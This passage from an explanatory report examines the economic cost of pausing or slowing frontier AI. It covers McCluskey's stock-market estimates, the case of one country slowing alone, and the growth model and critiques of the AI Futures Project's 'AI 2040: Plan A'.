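Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, estimated in May 2026 how a pause would affect share prices, both to protect his own investments and to judge how strongly people would oppose a pause. He assumes an international agency imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028 on data centres above a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. In his scenario, spending on training AI falls by 90 percent at first, and AI improves at a fifth of the speed it otherwise would. Cheaper computing power leads firms to run existing models more, which offsets some of the fall.

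In his central case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, drops 27.8 percent at once and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. The frontier AI companies immediately lose 69 percent of their value, chip makers 56 percent and the large cloud companies 34 percent. Companies in the index that have little to do with AI are down 12 percent at first but only 0.6 percent after a year.

McCluskey also varied how much of AI's near-term economic value depends on new frontier training runs rather than on refining and using existing models.

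| Share of near-term value that needs new training runs | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 | Immediate fall in large cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.2% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 27.8% | 34.1% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 38.9% |

People who think a slowdown costs little would choose the top row or an even lower figure, but the market falls by more than a fifth even in the top row. The length of the pause matters even less, since the index falls 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one.

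The main reason is probably McCluskey's assumption, in his central case, that regulation after the pause holds AI to half the progress it would make without restrictions. He projects that AI companies' revenue in 2040 would be $200 trillion with no pause and $26 trillion with one. If the pause merely delayed everything by two years, revenue in 2040 would be what he projects for 2038 without a pause, about $101 trillion. The cost of a temporary slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether it really ends. It also depends on his high expectations for unrestricted AI, since $200 trillion is about twice what the whole world produces now. He assumes that investors in 2028 will expect growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040, although he presents this as a guess about markets rather than his own forecast.

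This is one investor's model, and McCluskey calls some of its assumptions "fairly arbitrary". For example, he chose the share of value that depends on new training runs without measuring it. Share prices also don't measure output. A price reflects all the profits investors expect in future, so it can fall in a day because they expect less output in 2035. It also depends on who gets the gains. If a pause made computing power cheaper, chip makers would lose money that their customers would save, and the index could fall sharply with little loss of output.

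A crash can still damage the real economy. Households spend less when their savings shrink, and technology companies that have invested heavily in data centres might go bankrupt. McCluskey's post doesn't estimate GDP under a pause, so readers can't tell from it how large these effects would be. The post may be more useful for his second purpose, since shareholders who lose a quarter of their savings would lobby against a pause even if GDP barely changed.

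### Slowing alone

McCluskey's pause applies to every country, while the survey and Anthropic's scenarios cover only the United States. If one country slowed while others continued, the cost would depend on whether its firms could use foreign models.

If American companies stopped for two years while Chinese companies kept up their pace, American firms that could use Chinese models would see no progress until those models passed the halted American ones. After that, they would be as far behind where American companies would have been without the pause as Chinese companies had been before it, instead of two years behind. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind when it can copy from American models and would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. At 5.8 percent growth, a seven-month delay would lower GDP by about 2 percent and a 14-month delay by about 4 percent, compared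 with 7 percent for the full two years. At 20 percent growth, the losses would be about 9, 17 and 28 percent. These are best cases for a country that slows alone, because Chinese companies have far less computing power and probably couldn't keep up the old pace.

If the American government banned those models for security reasons, the country would bear the whole cost of the delay and also fall behind its competitors. Its companies might catch up quickly once they resumed, by copying what others had worked out in the meantime, as Chinese laboratories do now. Catching up would be much harder if AI had begun to speed up AI research in other countries.

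Using foreign models would also send some of the gains abroad. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. If foreign companies owned the models and data centres, American firms would still become more productive, but they would pay much of the gain to those companies. The United States would lose AI exports too. A country that slows alone may not get McCluskey's cheaper computing power, because foreign developers would buy the chips that its own companies no longer needed for training.

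If every country slows together, no country loses ground to a rival. But nobody can buy a better model elsewhere, so each country bears the full delay, and the world gives up more output than if one country slowed alone. Countries without frontier companies have no say in either case. If the United States slowed alone, a German or Brazilian firm that relies on American models would wait too, unless it switched to Chinese ones.

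## AI 2040: Plan A and growth under a capability ceiling

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a group of American forecasters called the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China slow AI together. This Plan A is meant to avoid both endings of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which either humans went extinct or a few people gained power that nobody could take back. The group expects the economy under Plan A to grow faster than any in history, despite the slowdown. Its growth figures assume the plan is adopted, so they describe a world the group hopes for but thinks unlikely.

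Aguirre and Tegmark would keep AI from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Plan A allows AI to combine all three up to the level of the best human experts and holds back only AI beyond that level.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, the American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China agrees. Without restraints, companies would have automated AI research and reached superintelligence in 2030. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the steps, based on the scenario's text as of October 4. During 2029 the two governments locate the world's AI chips and pause all new training, while existing models keep serving customers. Training resumes in 2030 under joint rules, and by 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field. Governments then hold the ceiling there for about five years while they work on making AI trustworthy,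 and cautiously allow superintelligence in 2040.

Scott Alexander, who drafted some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train the models, in data centres that both countries monitor, and anyone in the world could use the models.

Plan A starts with a halt of about a year, then sets a rising ceiling on capability, then holds that ceiling fixed for about five years. It never bans agents from ordinary work. Governments would treat the two sources of AI progress differently. They would hold back better algorithms, because nobody can recall a leaked algorithm, but let the stock of chips grow, because they can switch off a data centre. More chips would have large economic effects, because chips also run the AI that does the work.

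### How the authors get 50 percent growth

Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* (2026), a newsletter on the economics of AI, summarises the plan's economic model. The model assumes that AI will soon be able to replace people in research and development, and that work only humans can do contributes negligibly to output. It also leaves out most of the frictions that slow firms down. In the terms of the ten-task economy, it assumes that almost no weak links remain.

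Output depends mainly on how many chips and robots the economy has, and Plan A limits both. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a friendly critique by Peter McCluskey, quotes the main limits. Countries would let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States could have 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Companies would have to buy a permit for each robot, at around $200,000.

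The permit price reflects what firms would pay for one more robot beyond the cost of building it, so a price of $200,000 means the limit is holding back a lot of output. If three quarters of the 80 million robots were new in 2032, as fourfold growth would imply, permits for the new ones would raise $12 trillion for the government. The plan pays every American adult a "citizen's dividend" of $45,000 that year, which would cost about the same.

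Hamamoto reports that US output grows by about 50 percent in 2032. AI and robots do about a fifth of all labour by value that year, and about 85 percent by 2035. McCluskey puts US growth at a little over 80 percent a year from 2033 until 2039. These rates are well above what the growth literature calls explosive growth, even though they occur during a slowdown.

The number of AI workers behind these figures depends heavily on how efficiently the models run. Aguirre's conversion puts one H100 at about 10^15 operations a second, the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's guess for the human brain. If AI ran as efficiently as the brain, 5 billion chips could do the work of 5 billion people, about 30 times the American labour force. But if each AI worker needed 10^20 operations a second, Aguirre's estimate for o3, the same chips could do the work of only 50,000 people. The plan's growth therefore requires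 a huge gain in efficiency over the models of 2025, and that gain has to come while governments are deliberately slowing algorithmic progress.

### Checking the largest numbers

Accounts of the plan disagree about how high growth goes. Alexander writes of "double-digit and even triple-digit" growth, while McCluskey's figure for the United States stays below 100 percent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's director, gives about 85 percent by 2032–33 and adds that countries would cap growth at one doubling a year. Growth could then reach 100 percent only in years when a country hit the cap.

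Revisions may explain part of the difference. Alexander, writing on launch day, gives a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. By October, the revised "AI 2040: Plan A" gave $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. The job figures also vary. Rodriguez and Cox say 8 percent of Americans still work in 2036–37, but Hamamoto gives 17 percent in 2038.

The claim that world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, which would require average growth of 70 percent a year for ten years, comes from a footnote. The footnote said "200x orders of magnitude", a mistake that a reader of the announcement pointed out, but the rest of the footnote makes clear that the intended figure is 200 times.

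The American figures fall somewhat short of a 200-fold increase. Growth of 50 percent in 2032 and 82 percent in each of the next seven years multiplies output by about 100. The remaining doubling would have to come from 2030 and 2031, or from faster growth outside the United States. If world output grew by 50 percent in 2032 and then doubled every year through 2039, it would rise 192-fold. So 200 is near the top of what the plan's other numbers allow.

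A 200-fold rise in output also wouldn't make people 200 times better off in every respect. "AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that cognitive work and manufactured goods will become very cheap while land becomes more expensive. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes 100 times cheaper, and buy 100 times as many of them, while everything else stays the same. Output rises about 50-fold when valued at the old prices, but only doubles when valued at the new ones. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two, which gives a tenfold rise. When prices change this much, measured growth depends heavily on how statisticians weight the changes.

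Most of the new income would go to Americans. Average dividends for people elsewhere would be $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which "AI 2040" calls "a concession to political reality".

### Pausing only the very top

The growth in Plan A comes from AI that is general, works without supervision and can do a top expert's job. Aguirre's rules would in practice ban such systems. Plan A lets companies run billions of them, relying on guarded data centres to contain them. Plan A therefore supports the view that a slowdown is compatible with rapid growth when the capability ceiling is high, but it doesn't suggest that narrow AI or supervised tools would be enough.

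The timing of capability gains matters as much as the height of the ceiling. In the scenario, AI reaches expert level only in 2035, but output is already growing by about 50 percent a year in 2032, because the models permitted by then can do a fifth of all labour and the number of copies is rising quickly. After 2035 AI stops getting smarter, but growth stays above 80 percent a year because companies keep adding chips and robots, as in economic models of full automation.

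An alternative called "Plan A*" would have governments restrict the supply of computing power, which would also slow improvements in algorithms. A reader who had worked on Plan A proposed it in the online discussion of the plan and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of Plan A's authors ranked it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Plan A* might be equally safe, but it would probably produce much less growth because there would be far fewer chips to run AI workers.

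AI 2040: Plan A says in a footnote on world output that growth would be higher without its "severe limits" on AI progress and robot production. It still rejects the unrestricted path because it expects the faster growth to end in disaster. Suppose the world economy would grow 1,000-fold by 2040 without restrictions and 200-fold under Plan A. Plan A would then retain only about 20 percent of the growth, even though its economy would be richer than almost any economist expects an unrestricted one to be.

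That explains how Alexander can tell people who want faster AI that he imagines "our slow world as going much faster than they imagine their fast one". He is comparing his forecast for a restricted economy with theirs for an unrestricted one. The comparison may help persuade them, but if they are right about how fast AI can raise growth, Plan A would not deliver triple-digit growth either. Alexander accepts this, writing that if AI is only on track to bring a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters.

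### What Kokotajlo says about existing systems

According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, Kokotajlo also thinks that freezing AI at today's capabilities would still produce, in their words, "an internet-scale transformation over 20 years".

A Semafor reporter who also interviewed Kokotajlo makes a more generous version of the claim. In an opinion section under his own name, the reporter writes that current capabilities are enough to spur "a years-long wave of innovation and economic growth", given more data centres. The closest Kokotajlo himself came to saying this was "We're not exactly de-growthers", in defence of Plan A, under which AI would keep improving until 2035.

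An internet-scale transformation would mean less growth than it may sound, because neither electricity nor the internet lifted US growth above its usual 2 percent a year for long. Even if existing models added a full percentage point to growth every year, the economy after 20 years would be about 22 percent larger than without AI, a gain similar to the higher estimates for a halt.

Plan A would multiply output by 200 in ten years. Kokotajlo gives no growth rate for an economy limited to today's AI, but if existing models added one percentage point to annual growth, that economy would get less than a tenth of 1 percent of Plan A's gain by the end of the 2030s. People who want a halt can fairly cite him as saying that existing AI could still contribute a lot, but he doesn't think it would provide most of the growth.

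The AI Futures Project also describes a full halt, which it calls Plan S. Governments would ban research on better algorithms but let existing models keep running. Companies could roughly double AI use by moving chips from training to serving customers. Progress would be at least ten times slower than before the ban. The group is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might even be better than Plan A, but expects the agreement behind it to collapse within about a decade.

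McCluskey thinks slower growth would make Plan S less stable. A government that pays every adult $45,000 a year from permit fees can defend a slowdown more easily than one that asks people to go without. If he is right, growth helps keep Plan A's agreement in place. Alexander, by contrast, says hardly anyone else on the team was interested in whether the plan would please people who want fast growth. They were trying to work out how to survive, and the growth was a by-product.

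### Would automated research speed itself up?

AI 2040: Plan A slows the frontier because it predicts that AI research will speed itself up once AI can do it. Windfall Trust contrasts this with a model by Tom Cunningham of METR and others of how better AI speeds up AI research. They found that the returns are rising but are still too low for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They also found that automating AI research may do little for the economy if it mainly makes AI better at AI research rather than at other work.

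If Cunningham and his colleagues are right, unrestricted AI would raise growth more slowly than Plan A projects, so a ceiling would sacrifice less growth. But AI might also reach expert level later than 2035, since the plan slows research further, and the 80 percent growth would then come later or not at all. Kokotajlo now expects faster progress. He told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that there was about a 50 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, two years earlier than in the scenario.

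Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought accepts the possibility of rapid acceleration and worries that Plan A would make it worse. While governments held algorithms back, companies would keep building data centres. The growing stock of chips would make the plan's growth possible, but he compares it to dry tinder. If the agreement broke down, research would restart with far more computing power than before, and AI might improve much faster than it would have without a deal.

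"AI 2040: Plan A" anticipates this objection. Kokotajlo says that the plan needs a way to undo progress, because a race that resumed after the deal might have ten or even a hundred times more computing power. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement failed, partly by building American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. McCluskey is less worried about the speed of a later race, since researchers would know more about safety by then. Plan A's remedy would be very expensive, because the new data centres would be doing much of the world's work by the mid-2030s, and a breakdown of the deal would also cause an economic collapse.

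### Could the economy absorb it so quickly?

Critics have mostly attacked the growth figures. James Pethokoukis of AEI, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that there is a realistic scenario for 50 percent growth in one year "that isn't really science fantasy". He says even 50 percent over five years, or about 8 percent a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country. According to Windfall Trust, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that AI will spread so fast or that permit revenue alone could pay for the dividend.

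Forecasters who expect a great deal from AI also give lower growth rates than Plan A. McCluskey guesses that growth would be 30 to 60 percent, even though he expects governments to settle for weaker limits than Plan A proposes. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker expects economists to call their projection of 10 percent growth by 2035 insanely high and AI researchers to call it insanely low. The table shows how large the differences become if each rate lasts for seven years, as Plan A's does from 2033 to 2039.

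| Source | Growth a year | Output after seven years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10% | 1.9 |
| McCluskey, low | 30% | 6.3 |
| McCluskey, high | 60% | 27 |
| Plan A | 82% | 66 |

Hamamoto reports that the authors are uncertain about their economic model but confident in the broad picture, in which AI transforms the economy and gives governments enormous revenue. They don't offer the 50 percent figure as a precise forecast, although the size of the dividend depends on it.

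Kokotajlo partly agrees with the critics about human limits. In the interview he said that social life would change much more slowly than you would expect from the economic numbers, because people would still think at their normal speed while AI thought a hundred times faster. AI assistants would help people keep up, so he expects the pace of change to be somewhere in between. He was talking about politics and culture, but the same limit applies to the managers, regulators and customers who decide how quickly firms in most industries adopt new technology.

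The plan might still speed up adoption by having governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where other countries could monitor it. If robots built new factories there, nobody would have to persuade an old firm to reorganise. China's special economic zones let foreign companies do something similar from the 1980s. The zones would need land, power and raw materials, though, as well as outside buyers for their goods. They could also do little for hospitals, schools and other local services. McCluskey, who accepts most of the plan, says he is unsure what to make of the geographical limits.

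### Getting the deal

Even Plan A's authors doubt that governments will adopt it. Hamamoto reports their estimates of the chance as 3 to 15 percent, while Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20 percent. Semafor compares the politics to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside personal interest and greed. The authors reply that they assumed wise American leaders because they were writing a recommendation, but tried to make China and other rivals behave realistically.

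McCluskey expects the limit on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate, and he thinks it would slow growth significantly. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on the number each country already has. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. He expects Democrats to want a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans to want a loose one to create wealth. He would leave robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

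Alexander thinks the agreement could also fail if it went on too long. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades but expired in 2026, and the 2015 agreement with Iran barely survived two years. He adds that about 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips might escape inspection, and that a hidden project using them could become dangerous after a decade or more. For these reasons, "AI 2040: Plan A" aims for expert-level AI, and the safety research it could do, by the mid-2030s. An agreement that held AI at a lower level for fifty years would give up more growth and, according to Plan A, would probably not last.

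In August the AI Futures Project suggested starting with rules in the United States. One option would require companies to use about 70 percent of their computing power for serving customers and 25 percent for safety work that outsiders can inspect. Another would let companies automate their AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In September Kokotajlo asked senators to push the leading companies to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to around 10 percent.

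If the companies moved all of that capacity to customers, they could run about 80 percent more AI for them, and prices would probably fall. Existing models would spread faster and the frontier would slow, without an agreement with China. But growth would fall far short of Plan A's, because most of that growth comes from expert-level AI that nobody has built yet, and from billions of chips and millions of robots to put it to work.
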